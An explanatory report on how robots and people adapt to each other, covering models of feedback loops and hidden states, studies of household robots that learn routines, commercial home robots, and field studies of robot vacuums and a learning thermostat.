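# Human-robot co-adaptation: how robots learn from people while people adjust to robots

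## What does it mean for a person and a robot to adapt to each other?

In human-robot co-adaptation, a person and a robot each change their behaviour in response to the other over the same period. Roboticists, control theorists and psychologists study it in factories, on roads, in rehabilitation and in homes.

Suppose a home robot serves lunch to a person who eats at no fixed time between noon and one o'clock. The robot logs the person's lunchtimes for two weeks, computes an average of 12:30, and begins to bring a plate at that time. The person starts eating when the food arrives. From then on, the robot logs lunches at about 12:30, and its estimate of the person's lunchtime looks more certain every week.

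This robot is imaginary, but research prototypes come close to it. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) describes a robot that follows the rule "when the person sits down, bring the cereal". If the person then takes vitamins before touching the cereal, the robot rewrites the rule and brings the vitamins next time.

The lunch example runs through four steps:

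1. The robot observes what the person does (lunch at 12:10 on Monday, at 12:50 on Tuesday).
2. It updates its prediction of what the person will do next.
3. It acts on the prediction and brings the plate.
4. The person adjusts to the robot's action, and the adjusted behaviour is what the robot observes next.

The last step turns a learning procedure into a feedback loop, because the robot's action changes the person's behaviour and the robot then learns from that behaviour.

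### Who adapts to whom

If the person never adjusts, only the robot adapts. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulates a clear case of this. In each simulated household, one resident falls ill, stays at home for ten days and recovers. During the illness, the household's glasses and laptops turn up in different rooms. The robot has to keep track of where things are, but it can't affect where they go because the simulation fixes every object's movements before the robot starts searching.

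People adapt to what an ordinary computer interface requires of them, but the interface does not adapt to them, as Ahlberg, Axelsson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Co-adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation*. The same is true of many robots that take instructions in plain language. Their designers train a model once and often leave its parameters unchanged after delivery. *SIL* (2025) argues that this leaves all the work of reaching an understanding to the user, who has to find out which phrasings the robot can handle.

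*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) describes a tower-building task in which both sides adapt. Each round, a person and a robot arm each add a block to their own tower, and the robot earns a reward when its tower matches the person's. The robot can easily learn to match someone who builds the same tower every time. But a competitive partner who sees the robot picking green blocks may switch to orange, so picking green no longer earns the reward. A collaborative partner copies the robot's last choice, and others ignore the robot. The robot cannot tell in advance which kind of partner it has, and the same person can change from one kind to another during the task.

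### Policies, rewards and hidden states

A policy is a rule for choosing each action based on the observations so far. "Bring lunch at 12:30 unless the person is on the phone" is a policy. People have policies too, in the sense that a researcher can describe their behavior with such a rule.

Rewards and costs are numbers that score outcomes for one party, which aims for high rewards and low costs. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, apply this to housework. Each goal that a person completes has a value, and each action the person takes towards it has a cost in effort. They measure a robot's usefulness as ΔV − ΔC, where ΔV is the change in the total value of completed goals and ΔC is the change in total cost, both compared with what would have happened without the robot. For example, a robot lowers the cost if it brings a plate at the right moment and saves the person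 some cooking, but raises it if it brings the plate at the wrong moment and the person has to put it back in the fridge.

Whether the moment is right depends on things the robot cannot see. For example, a meal is worth more to someone who is hungry. Hunger, fatigue and willingness to adapt are all part of the hidden state, which is everything about the person that matters to the task but that the robot must infer because it cannot observe it.

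Most mathematical models of co-adaptation use a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. For every state *s* and action *a*, it specifies a reward R(*s*, *a*) and the probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that the next state will be *s′*. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict what happens next. Solving the process means finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones.

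In the partially observable version (POMDP), the agent receives only noisy observations of the state. It therefore keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) gives a standard example in which an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. Opening the treasure's door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's location 85% of the time.

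Suppose the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left. Its belief that the tiger is there rises from 50% to 85%. Opening the right-hand door would now earn an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points, so the agent should listen again. If the second sound also comes from the left, the belief rises to about 97%, and opening the same door would earn about +6.7 points on average. This is why a good policy sometimes puts effort into gathering information before it acts. A lunch robot could likewise ask whether the person is hungry, though the question would be a small interruption.

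The difference is that listening does not move the tiger, whereas asking the person about lunch may well prompt them to eat.

A static human model assumes that people always respond to a given robot action in the same way, while a dynamic human model lets their response change as they gain experience with the robot. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an autonomous car that merges in front of a human driver. Under a static model, the driver slows down each time. Under a dynamic model, the driver may lose patience after several merges and accelerate to close the gap.

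The formal model of Sagheb and colleagues has three layers. The physical state *s* holds the positions and speeds of the cars, which the robot can measure. The other two layers are hidden from the robot: *z* is the driver's current strategy, such as aggressive or defensive, and *φ* is the set of rules by which the driver changes strategy in response to the robot. All three can change after each step, and the robot's action affects each of them. What Sagheb and colleagues call a static model may let *z* change but holds *φ* constant, so the modeled person reacts to the robot, but always by the same rules. Patel and Chernova also use "static" for a recording of a person's day, which cannot react at all. In the bounded-memory model, developed by other researchers, the hidden quantity is adaptability, the probability that a person switches to the robot's way of doing a task.

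Sagheb and colleagues also give a test for influence. A robot's policy is influential if it earns more reward than the robot's original policy and causes the person to behave differently. They introduce influence as intentional change, but the test does not require intention. The lunch robot would pass, provided it earns reward for arriving just as the meal starts, even if its designers only wanted a punctual waiter. Here, unintended shaping means lasting changes in habits or preferences that neither the designer nor the person set out to produce.

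### From seconds to years

People and robots adapt to each other at several speeds at once, and the fastest adaptation is in movement. People who repeat a motion next to a partner tend to fall into a common rhythm and path within a few repetitions. Psychologists call this entrainment, and *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) cites studies that found it with robot partners too. The effect is limited to short, precisely repeated motions and does not help a robot predict which part of a job its partner will take on next.

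Over minutes, people learn to do a particular task with a particular machine. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), participants shared control of a robotic hand with its software. On average, they took 306 seconds to finish the first trial, 251 for the second and 235 for the third. Participants used three versions of the software, and the experimenters varied the order, so the improvement came from the people rather than from later versions being better.

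Habits such as the lunch hour take weeks, and skills and preferences can shift over years. There is less evidence about the longer periods. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) sketches how these speeds might combine on a factory floor. Within one shift, a robot gives more room to a technician who cuts corners. Across shifts, it learns from an operator who keeps waving it aside. Over months, the operators learn where the robots give way and begin to depend on it. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why a one-hour experiment can miss the most important change, because nobody depends on the robot yet on the first day.

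### A crowded vocabulary

Researchers have not settled on terms for these processes. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviewed 77 studies published before January 2024. Of these, 26 used the concept of mutual adaptation, 19 co-adaptation, 17 co-learning, 13 mutual learning and 9 co-evolution, with some overlap. Researchers sometimes use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and the prefix "co" can mean either "collaborative" or "mutual". They also sometimes describe adaptation as mutual when only one side adapts. One example in the review is a prosthetic hand that learns to recognise its wearer's movement patterns.

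van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021), in *Becoming Team Members*, had already complained of the confusion and proposed a division by duration, persistence and intention. In their scheme co-adaptation takes seconds to hours and its results may not last. Co-learning takes hours to weeks, has improvement as its explicit goal and leaves behaviour that persists. Co-evolution goes on for weeks to years without such a goal. They also treat co-adaptation as one stage of co-learning, which alternates with a stage in which the partners communicate about what they have learned and so make it stick.

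This report uses "co-adaptation" for any two-way adjustment over the same period, whether it takes a minute or a decade, because the loop has the same four steps in either case. Co-learning is co-adaptation over repeated encounters in which the partners build up lasting ways of working together. What van Zoelen and colleagues call co-evolution counts as long-running co-adaptation.

A second group of terms describes only the robot's side. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, distinguish customisation, adaptation and personalisation. In customisation, the user changes a setting, such as the robot's voice, and it stays that way until the user changes it again. The robot initiates the change in both adaptation and personalisation, but only personalisation involves keeping a model of the individual. A robot adapts when it lowers its voice in a quiet room,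 which it can do without such a model. Fitting reminders to an older person's daily routine is personalisation, because the robot has to build a model of that person and keep it up to date. Andriella and colleagues present the three as regions on a continuum, since one robot may do all of them in a single conversation.

From here on, this report uses "personalisation" in their sense, and the lunch robot is an example. "Adaptation" on its own has its everyday meaning, a change of behaviour in response to something, and applies to both people and robots.

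### What happens to the data

For the first two weeks, the lunch robot's log recorded how one person eats when left alone, but after that it recorded how the person eats when a robot brings a plate at 12:30. The robot's predictions are performative in the sense used in *Performative Prediction* (2020), because acting on them changes the outcome they were supposed to predict. The paper's examples include traffic forecasts that reroute drivers.

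The log can greatly understate how much a person's preferred lunchtime varies. Suppose the robot serves lunch at 12:30, and this pulls each meal 80% of the way from the time the person would have chosen to 12:30. Lunches that would have fallen between 12:00 and 1:00 now fall between 12:24 and 12:36, so the person seems to keep a regular schedule. If a new job moves their preferred time from 12:30 to 1:30, the next lunch in the log is at 12:42, and a shift of an hour shows up as 12 minutes. If the robot resets its schedule to each new lunchtime, it will get to 1:30 eventually, in smaller and smaller steps. If the pull is 100%, it never will, because the person eats at whatever time the robot picks and the log gives the robot no reason to change. Provided the person would rather have warm food than wait for their own preferred time, this is an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing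 its behaviour alone.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that acting on a prediction may also make it inaccurate, rather than self-fulfilling. For example, the competitive tower builder abandons green because the robot has learned to expect it.

The log is still accurate: the person did eat at 12:30, and may be glad of a regular lunch. But there is no record of the same day without the robot, which Patel and Chernova's measure of usefulness requires for comparison. The missing comparison also distorts the evaluation of robots. When Patel and Chernova tested methods that had done well against fixed records of human behaviour on a simulated person who adapts, performance fell sharply, and some of the methods made more work than they saved. Their simulated person was a language model, so the size of the drop in a real home is unknown.

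Recommender systems have the same difficulty on a far larger scale. People's choices train the system, and the system's suggestions affect their next choices. *Social Physics* (2026) observes that there is often no group left for comparison who haven't been exposed to the suggestions. A household could at least switch the robot off for a few days and see when the person eats lunch, although by then they may have got used to eating at 12:30.

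## How does a robot learn a household's routines and keep up when they change?

Before delivery, the manufacturer can train the lunch robot to carry a plate without spilling anything, because that job is much the same in every home. But the manufacturer can't know that this person eats at around 12:30 and keeps the plates in the left-hand cupboard, so the robot has to learn those facts in the home or the owner has to enter them.

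In 2026, robot companies reported rapid progress on general skills, but research on household routines is at an earlier stage. Two of the year's studies relied on simulated homes and on video of one person at a desk.

### Learning from film of other people's chores

Much of the training for general skills now comes from recordings of people. *Project Go-Big*, from the California company Figure, describes a humanoid robot that learned to find its way through cluttered rooms using only first-person video of humans. Figure has since built a phone app through which it pays people to film themselves making beds, folding laundry or stocking shelves. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the app had over 44,000 weekly users at its public launch and was taking in 30 minutes of video every second. Each 1,000 hours of footage covered 373 tasks in 116 environments. To keep the collection varied,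 the company discards clips too similar to ones it already has.

Figure uses this collection, called Index, to pretrain a neural network. The network first learns to predict actions from the whole collection, then learns a particular chore from a smaller set of examples. In September 2026 the company tested how much this helps in unfamiliar homes. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there without new training.

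Figure's robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), tidying meant putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each toy, and a folded towel had to have its four corners within an inch of each other. There was no partial credit, and a run failed if a person stepped in for safety. Figure had collected its examples of each chore elsewhere, with different toys, towels and bedding, and it did not adjust the network from one home to the next.

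The pretrained robot succeeded in 56% of attempts, or 237 of 420 according to Леви's column *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A version with the same examples of each chore but no pretraining succeeded in 9%. Since pretraining was the only difference between the two versions, what the network learned from strangers' chores evidently carries over to new homes. Figure's previous system needed recordings from the rooms where it would work.

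Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, trained its networks on robot data first and human recordings afterwards. The networks came to represent human and robot movements in similar ways only when the robot data was large and varied. Figure began with the human recordings, so more than one training order seems to work.

Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that a 56% success rate is still too low for a household product, which would have to work almost every time. The test also did not involve anyone's routine. The robot could make a bed in an unfamiliar house without knowing who sleeps there or when they get up.

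### What the first buyers get

1X (2026) announced in April that its factory in Hayward, California, had begun full-scale production of NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. The company had taken five days to sell its first year's production of over 10,000 robots. The first robots were going to its own laboratory and to internal home tests, and the company planned to ship to customers later in the year. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. In October, the outlet still described the deliveries as company plans.

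NEO can do only basic chores by itself. The owner schedules these by voice or in an app, as SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains. For unfamiliar jobs, the owner can book a 1X employee, who sees through the robot's cameras and steers it with a virtual-reality headset. In an early press trial, a person steered the robot the whole time, and it still took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge. These sessions also improve NEO's AI model, so the robot should need less help with a similar job next time.

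A schedule that the owner sets is customisation in the sense used above, so if lunch moves to one o'clock, somebody has to tell the robot. The remote sessions mostly teach the robot how to do chores, and much less about who in the household does what and when.

Alper Canberk, a developer at Sunday Robotics, told WFTV, a Florida television station, that many robot models still have little effective memory. A robot carrying a plate to the dishwasher may lose sight of the table before it can see the dishwasher, so it needs a lasting record of the home. Canberk's team trained its model on 3D scans of more than 500 homes and gave it a map to consult as it worked. The map helps with rooms and furniture, which mostly stay put, but to keep track of mugs, laptops and people, the robot also needs a record of where they were and when.

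### From sightings to predictions

The basic unit of such a record is a sighting, which states that the robot saw a certain object in a certain place at a certain time. Suppose a robot has to fetch someone's mug every morning:

1. It logs each sighting of the mug (kitchen counter, Tuesday, 8:10).
2. It predicts where the mug will be this morning.
3. It goes to that room.
4. If the mug is not there, it looks elsewhere and logs where the mug turns up.

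A robot can predict activities in the same way, by logging what the person does and when, and then estimating what comes next.

Choosing how much weight to give old sightings is difficult. Say the robot has seen the mug on 20 mornings, 16 times in the kitchen and 4 times in the study, so it looks in the kitchen first. Then the person starts working from home, and the mug is in the study every morning. A robot that goes by total counts will keep trying the kitchen first until the study's count is higher, which takes 13 mornings. A robot that goes by the latest sighting will switch after one morning, but it will also switch after a single odd morning.

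It would be better to keep both patterns and record when each applies, for example that the mug is in the study when the person works from home. A list of sightings doesn't include that condition, but a language model could write it down. This is the appeal of memories made of written summaries, in which a model reviews the day's sightings each night and revises a set of notes about the household. The risk is that the model must select what to keep before anyone knows what will matter later.

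### When an illness comes back

Wang and Srivastava compared the two kinds of memory in simulated households with two or three residents, eight or nine rooms and 76 to 104 objects. The residents followed their normal routine for the first 13 days. On days 14 to 23, one resident stayed home ill, so a glass that usually stood in the kitchen was more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand. The normal routine then resumed until day 31.

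The robot had to find an object eight times a day and could look in up to three rooms each time. Whenever it looked into a room, it recorded every object there and the names of any residents present, but nobody told it that anyone was ill.

The simplest method used no language model. For each object, the robot kept a list of every room where it had seen that object, most recent first, and searched the rooms in that order. It updated the list after searching each room.

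Two other methods relied on notes alone. In one, called a claim store, a language model kept a list of statements about the household, each with a condition under which it was supposed to hold. In the other, a "playbook", the model added, rewrote and merged notes after reflecting on the day. Wang and Srivastava also let the same language model read up to forty of the latest sightings of the object in question, once without any notes and once with them. Over ten households and 2,480 questions for each method, the results were:

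| What the robot used to choose a room | First room right | Found within three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Sightings and notes, read by a language model | 85.6% | 96.6% |
| Sightings only, read by a language model | 85.2% | 95.9% |
| List of past rooms, no language model | 82.1% | 95.0% |
| Notes only (claim store) | 77.0% | 86.9% |
| Notes only (playbook) | 76.0% | 85.3% |

The differences among the top three methods are too small to be reliable, so the list did about as well as a language model reading the raw sightings. When Wang and Srivastava hid the notes from the model in the claim store, its first choice of room was right 23.5 percentage points less often. But the notes made no measurable difference when the model could already read the sightings.

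The list beat the notes partly because the robot updated it after each room it looked into, while the model revised its notes only at night. With nightly updates, the list did no better than the claim store. But timing does not explain the whole lead. In a rerun, the model scored 75.8% with the claim store alone, 79.9% when it also saw that day's sightings, and 84.1% when it saw the older sightings too.

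On the first day of the illness, every method's first choice was right for only about a third of the objects whose usual place had changed. The methods all improved over the following days. When the resident recovered on day 24, accuracy dropped sharply again because the robot was still predicting the objects' sick-day places.

The ten-household run contained one illness, so Wang and Srivastava ran a further test of whether experience of one illness helps with the next. They ran three households for 50 days, with 24 questions a day, and made the same resident ill again on days 32 to 41. For objects that moved to a different room both times, they measured how far first-room accuracy fell on the first day of each illness. With the list, it fell by 59 points the first time and 31 the second. With a language model reading only the sightings, it fell by 47 points and then 25. The drops hardly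 shrank with the claim store (51 and 48) or the playbook (66 and 63).

An old sighting on the list can shorten the robot's search, though it doesn't prevent the first mistake. By day 31 the entry for the glass might read "kitchen, bedroom". When the illness returns, the robot looks in the kitchen first, then finds the glass in the bedroom. It moves the bedroom to the top of the list, so it gets the next question about the glass right at the first attempt. This would also explain why the list showed no improvement in the second illness when the robot updated it only at night. The bedroom was still on the list, but it could not move to the top until the day was over.

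To test whether the improvement came from the first illness, Wang and Srivastava replayed the 50 days and deleted every sighting from days 14 to 23 as the robot made it. With the list, the drop on day 32 grew from 31 points to 61, about the same as in the first illness. For the language model that read only the sightings, the drop grew from 25 points to 33, well short of the 47 in the first illness. This smaller change is within the margin of error, which is wide because each household had only 4 to 11 relevant questions on day 32. The robot also often came across a moved object within hours, so it is hard to tell remembering from quick relearning.

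### Why no note recorded the illness

In the ten-household run, a week after the resident recovered, the notes contained 426 statements that put an object in a room it had moved to during the illness. None of them mentioned sickness. The language model had attached a time of day to 238 of the statements, "always" to 133, and various other conditions to 43. The remaining 12 mentioned that a person was at home, which was also true on healthy days.

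The model had tracked where objects were but not why they moved. When the resident was ill and a glass was on the nightstand at three in the afternoon, the model learned to expect it there in the afternoons. Once the resident recovered and the glass was back in the kitchen, the model replaced that rule and kept no record of when to look in the bedroom.

The model could predict the effects of an illness when told about one. In eight further runs, Wang and Srivastava told it on the night of day 13 that a resident was ill and staying at home, and asked what would change. Each time, its answer listed the rooms that person's things would move to. For 47 of the 59 questions about those things the next day, the robot went to a room on that list.

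But the explanation rarely stayed in the notes. In one run, the robot saw the resident, Tomas, in the office on day 14. That night the model deleted the note that he was unwell, and in the same update recorded his glass on the bedroom nightstand as an ordinary fact. In three of the eight runs, the illness disappeared from the notes within three nights, and in four more it disappeared between nights 17 and 28. Each night the model received the day's sightings and its own notes, but no earlier sightings, so it could not check whether a discarded explanation had fitted the rest of the week.

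Keeping the sightings avoids this, and they take up little space, under 75 kilobytes a day or about 27 megabytes a year. However, the language model reads only a limited number of them at once. Only eight healthy days separated the two illnesses. If the second illness had come a year later, the forty latest sightings of a glass would probably all have been from healthy days, and the robot would have needed a way to search further back. A good note about the cause would help with that, if the model could be relied on to write one and leave it unchanged.

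### Rules that change overnight

In Wang and Srivastava's simulation, the robot waits for someone to ask for an object. A robot that acts before anyone asks has to learn when to help as well as where things are. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, the October 2026 paper with the cereal and vitamins example, tests a written memory for this purpose.

The robot's memory divides a routine into phases, such as preparing a meal, eating and working. Each phase has rules that link a cue to a task ("when the person pours cereal, bring the milk"), and an observable event, such as picking up a spoon, marks the move to the next phase. Once a second during the day, a model that interprets images processes the memory and the latest camera frames, then selects a task or no action. A separate model controls the arm. The memory stays fixed until evening, when the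 image model uses the day's video, a log of the robot's actions and any user feedback to rewrite the rules. This update takes about a minute and does not retrain either model.

Much of the memory's content comes from things the person did without help. One evening, for example, the video showed the person putting the bag of cereal straight back into storage. Under the existing rule, the robot would put the cereal away when the person set the bag down on the desk or reached for the milk, but this time the bag never touched the desk. The model therefore added an earlier cue, the moment the person finishes pouring.

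The researchers filmed one person doing the same breakfast and desk routine for about four minutes a day on five days, and marked by hand when each of six tasks would have been helpful. Without a memory, the model almost never identified when to bring milk, since many people eat cereal dry. With the memory, it identified none of the right moments for milk on the first day, 87% on the second, after one evening's review, and 69% on the fifth. Even on the fifth day, it identified only 15% of the right moments to put the cereal away.

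The system also became more intrusive. On the first day, it correctly did nothing in 90% of the moments when no help was due, but by the fifth day this had fallen to 74%. Phases partly limit the problem. In a version whose memory was a plain list of rules, the evening review widened the cue for bringing milk to include holding the bowl, and the system then repeatedly called for milk while the person was eating. The version with phases avoided this error because it had no rule about bringing milk during the eating phase.

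To test a change of routine, the researchers switched from cereal to a second scenario, in which the person takes vitamins with water and then drinks a can of Coke while working. They compared three memories over five days of the new routine:

- a frozen memory, which kept the cereal rules unchanged
- an evolving memory, which started with the cereal rules and changed every evening
- a from-scratch memory, which started empty and also changed every evening

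On the first day, the evolving memory did worse than no memory because the cereal rules misled the model. After one evening's review, it caught up with the from-scratch memory, and the two stayed close from then on. The frozen memory was worse than no memory throughout. When the researchers reversed the switch, going from vitamins to cereal, the evolving memory took until the third day to approach the from-scratch one.

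An outdated memory is therefore worse than none, but one or two evenings of revision are enough to repair it. In this comparison, knowing the old routine also gave the robot no lasting advantage in learning the new one. The experiment did not test a return to cereal after a week of vitamins. The robot might do badly then, because the new vitamin rule overwrote the cereal rule, much as Wang and Srivastava's notes overwrote the bedroom. Keeping the video, or at least the earlier versions of the rules, might prevent this.

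The robot must also be able to carry out the task it chooses. The arm attempted each of the six tasks ten times and succeeded in 41 of the 60 attempts. It brought the cereal nine times out of ten, but the milk only three. The arm ran on a general skill model from Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which the researchers had trained further on ten demonstrations of each task.

### Residents who take no notice of the robot

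In both studies, people change their routines for reasons unrelated to the robot. Wang and Srivastava's resident falls ill on day 14 whatever the robot does. The person at the desk swaps cereal for vitamins because the experiment requires it. The researchers also scored the memory's predictions on recorded video, so bringing milk at the wrong time could not interrupt anyone's breakfast.

In a real kitchen, the robot's help would change the recordings it learns from. The evening review looks for things the person fetched without help, but once the robot brings the milk every morning, the person no longer fetches it. Someone who has started to prefer dry cereal may pour the milk anyway because it is already on the desk. The list of rooms has a similar weakness. If the robot puts glasses away in the kitchen, it will see them there, and its list will increasingly reflect its own tidying.

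The log of the robot's actions would help with part of this, since the evening review could use it to separate the mornings when the robot brought the milk from those when the person did. But like the lunch robot's log, it doesn't show what would have happened on the same morning without the robot.

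## How do people change their habits when a learning device moves in?

In some field studies, researchers recorded what households did without the robot, either by visiting before it arrived or by giving other families an ordinary appliance. The longest of these studies used robot vacuums that didn't learn anybody's routine, so the results mainly show how people adjusted to the robot. A thermostat is the best-documented household device that learned a routine while people adjusted to it.

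### A vacuum that works by itself

Jodi Forlizzi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave six families in Pennsylvania either a Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum, or a handheld stick vacuum that cleaned about as well. The families kept diaries and took photographs over a year. According to *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life*, the US National Science Foundation's account of the study, the Roomba changed who cleaned and when, while the stick vacuum changed nobody's routine. In the Roomba homes, more men and young people joined in, often in pairs, and older women stopped cleaning at set times and cleaned when the occasion arose. One 13-year-old moved the robot into her bedroom, and her mother said that she now cleaned the room every week without being nagged.

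The comparison suggests that getting a new appliance and keeping a diary are not enough to change who cleans. Forlizzi attributed the difference to the robot's ability to work by itself. But a robot is also more novel than a stick vacuum, and six families are too few to separate the two explanations.

*Robots in the Wild* (Sung, Christensen and Grinter, 2009) describes a larger study with no comparison appliance. The researchers gave Roombas to 30 households around Atlanta and visited each home five times: a week before the robot came, on the day it arrived, and two weeks, two months and six months later. One household dropped out before the final visit. On the first visit, the researchers photographed the rooms, and each household drew a floor plan and marked where it planned to run the robot. On later visits, households marked where they had run it.

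In *Domestic Robot Ecology*, Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010) report that every household at first marked the whole indoor area for the robot. By six months, people tended to run it in one room at a time, partly because it could not map the house. One family had planned to use it on all three floors but ended up using it only in the busiest areas, such as the living room and kitchen.

### What people moved and what wore off

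In its first weeks in the Atlanta homes, the Roomba broke a full-length mirror, damaged furniture and got stuck on rugs and cables. In response, people folded up rugs, lifted cables off the floor and blocked the robot's path with toy cars before each run. They also made permanent changes, such as putting a book under a lamp to keep the robot from climbing its base and cutting the tassels off a rug.

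The preparation became a habit, and six months on, people still quickly folded the rugs and put away the cables before the robot ran. They also had a new chore, maintaining the robot, and some kept its cleaning brush next to their house keys as a reminder. People who hid the robot behind a couch forgot to use it, so they looked for a discreet place where they would still see it on the way out.

Some people stopped using their robots. One man stopped after a few runs because he had to clear the floor for it, which he had said beforehand would put him off using one. Another household liked the cleaning but gave up after five months of breakdowns.

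The excitement was shorter-lived. For about a month, people tried the robot in places like the porch or a van, and ran it more often than the floors required. In the first two weeks, 19 households talked to the robot, but only 12 still did at six months. The children who had been keen to switch it on had stopped by the two-month visit. After two months, Sung and colleagues saw little change in who used the robot or how often, and they suggest two months as the minimum for observing settled habits.

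The robot's effect on who did the housework is less clear. In three of the Atlanta households, children aged 9 to 12 became the main users within the first weeks. They emptied the bin and changed the filters, and knew the procedure better than their parents did. But one of these families seems to have lost interest later. At two weeks it ticked ten of the eleven activities on the researchers' checklist, and at the final visit it ticked none, not even cleaning.

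Bauwens and Fink (2012), in *Will Your Household Adopt Your New Robot?*, gave Roombas to nine Swiss households for six months and found that none renegotiated who cleaned. This does not necessarily contradict the Atlanta result, since a rate of three households in 30 would predict only about one in nine. The Swiss households differed sharply in whether they took to the robot. Two weeks after delivery, three were convinced, four used it now and then, and two were about to stop. Every household was still in the same group when the study ended.

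The three convinced households either had floors that suited the robot or rearranged them. One man spent a Sunday afternoon fixing his Wi-Fi box to the wall to get the cables off the floor, and he put his coffee table on the couch whenever the robot ran. He stopped using his old vacuum. A mother who had swept under the kitchen table three times a day no longer needed to. The other six households made no comparable changes. One woman kept her sculptures and piles of books on the floor because she saw no reason to move them for a vacuum cleaner. Early reactions may have lasted because a robot that got stuck in the first two weeks would keep getting stuck until someone cleared the floor.

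Researchers can see that a rug has been trimmed, but they mostly have to rely on what people tell them about how often a robot runs. Sung and colleagues had planned to use diaries and disposable cameras, but only one of the first four households recorded anything, and the woman who did used her own diary. People later struggled to remember how often they had used the robot. One woman said she didn't keep track of the Roomba any more than she did of her refrigerator. Others felt guilty about neglecting it and talked about how often they should have used it. The researchers therefore added indirect checks, such as asking when the robot makes a sound, which a regular user would know.

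### A thermostat that learns from every adjustment

The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat with machine learning in the United States. Over about a week, it built a heating and cooling schedule from the temperature changes people made, and it kept revising the schedule as they made more. If its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours, the Nest treated the home as empty and switched to an energy-saving temperature.

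Yang and Newman, in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought a learning thermostat. In ten of the households, the main user also kept a diary for three weeks and sent in weekly screenshots of the schedule and of the hours the heating or cooling had run. The screenshots let the researchers compare what people said with what the device had done. The sample was far from typical, as 18 of the 19 main users were men and most participants were well off and keen on technology.

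One owner's first weeks with a Nest thermostat show the feedback loop between user and device. He kept changing the temperature because the device was new and fun to use. The Nest treated these experiments as his routine and produced a schedule that was, in his words, "all over the map". He erased it and started again, this time making no more than three changes a day to give the device better data.

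The Nest also learned the wrong schedule from changes that people made for good reasons. Another owner's pregnant daughter came to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down. The Nest added the lower temperature to the daily schedule. In February 2012 this owner had said that the thermostat understood what he found comfortable, but by August he was thinking of taking it off the wall.

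This happened because the schedule-learning software recorded the adjustment but not its cause, such as guests, activities or the weather outside. People also had no convenient way to mark a change as temporary, so an exception looked like a new routine, as with the sick resident's glass in Wang and Srivastava's simulation. People with regular habits had less trouble, since they made fewer exceptions. Nine participants said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and eight said the learning worked poorly.

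Owners found several ways around these problems:

- Some edited the learned schedule by hand to clear out small changes, and checked it regularly for new ones.
- One wrote the whole schedule himself because he did not want the Nest to learn from his family, who often forgot to adjust the temperature before going out.
- One found his home at about 80°F while he was working there, because the Nest had assumed that he was out. He switched off the automatic away setting, then walked past the sensor once an hour for six hours in case that had not worked.
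- One couple kept pressing the thermostat to tell it that they were at home.

The workarounds often had side effects. The man who walked past the sensor later found that his air conditioning had run all day in an empty home, because he had turned off the feature that would have prevented it. The couple's thermostat no longer switched to its away setting as often as they wanted. The husband suspected that they had corrected it too much, but months later he blamed its position on the wall. After the owner with the erratic schedule deleted the temporary changes, the Nest stopped learning from him, which he thought was probably his own fault, and he had to enter everything manually.

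In these cases, people were adjusting to a learning procedure they could only guess at. Yang and Newman call this co-adaptation and note that people were willing to do it even when they only partly understood the device.

People also changed their habits less deliberately, because the Nest made the temperature easy to change. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer to avoid touching it. With the Nest, she adjusted the temperature from her phone. Another owner turned up the heat from bed. Because people made many of these adjustments for comfort, the Nest could learn a more comfortable schedule that used more energy. Participants had hoped to save energy, but many could not tell whether they had.

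### The same homes a year later

Most of the diary keepers had owned their Nest for less than three weeks when they began, so the first study covered the period when they were most attentive to it. For *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014), Yang, Newman and Forlizzi returned to nine of the households and interviewed 15 people 12 to 21 months after installation.

In the early months, many participants reviewed the Nest's schedule, studied its record of energy use and looked for savings. One noticed that his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day, raised the temperature by one degree and cut this to six or seven hours. By the follow-up, most participants touched the Nest only to make their homes warmer or cooler. Many had not looked at the schedule or the record for over six months, and only two people said explicitly that they still watched the Nest to save energy.

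The researchers asked people to look at their current schedules and energy records during the interview. In four of the nine households, the Nest was not doing what its owners believed. One man's thermostat had been cooling his empty home at weekends. He had never checked its away setting, which was 80°F, lower than the 85°F he used on ordinary days when he was out. A couple thought both their Nests were adjusting the temperature to suit them, but one had no schedule, even though its learning feature was on. Another man had not checked his for about a year. "I just have faith in it," he said, and explained that it was computerised and lit up when he put his hand near it.

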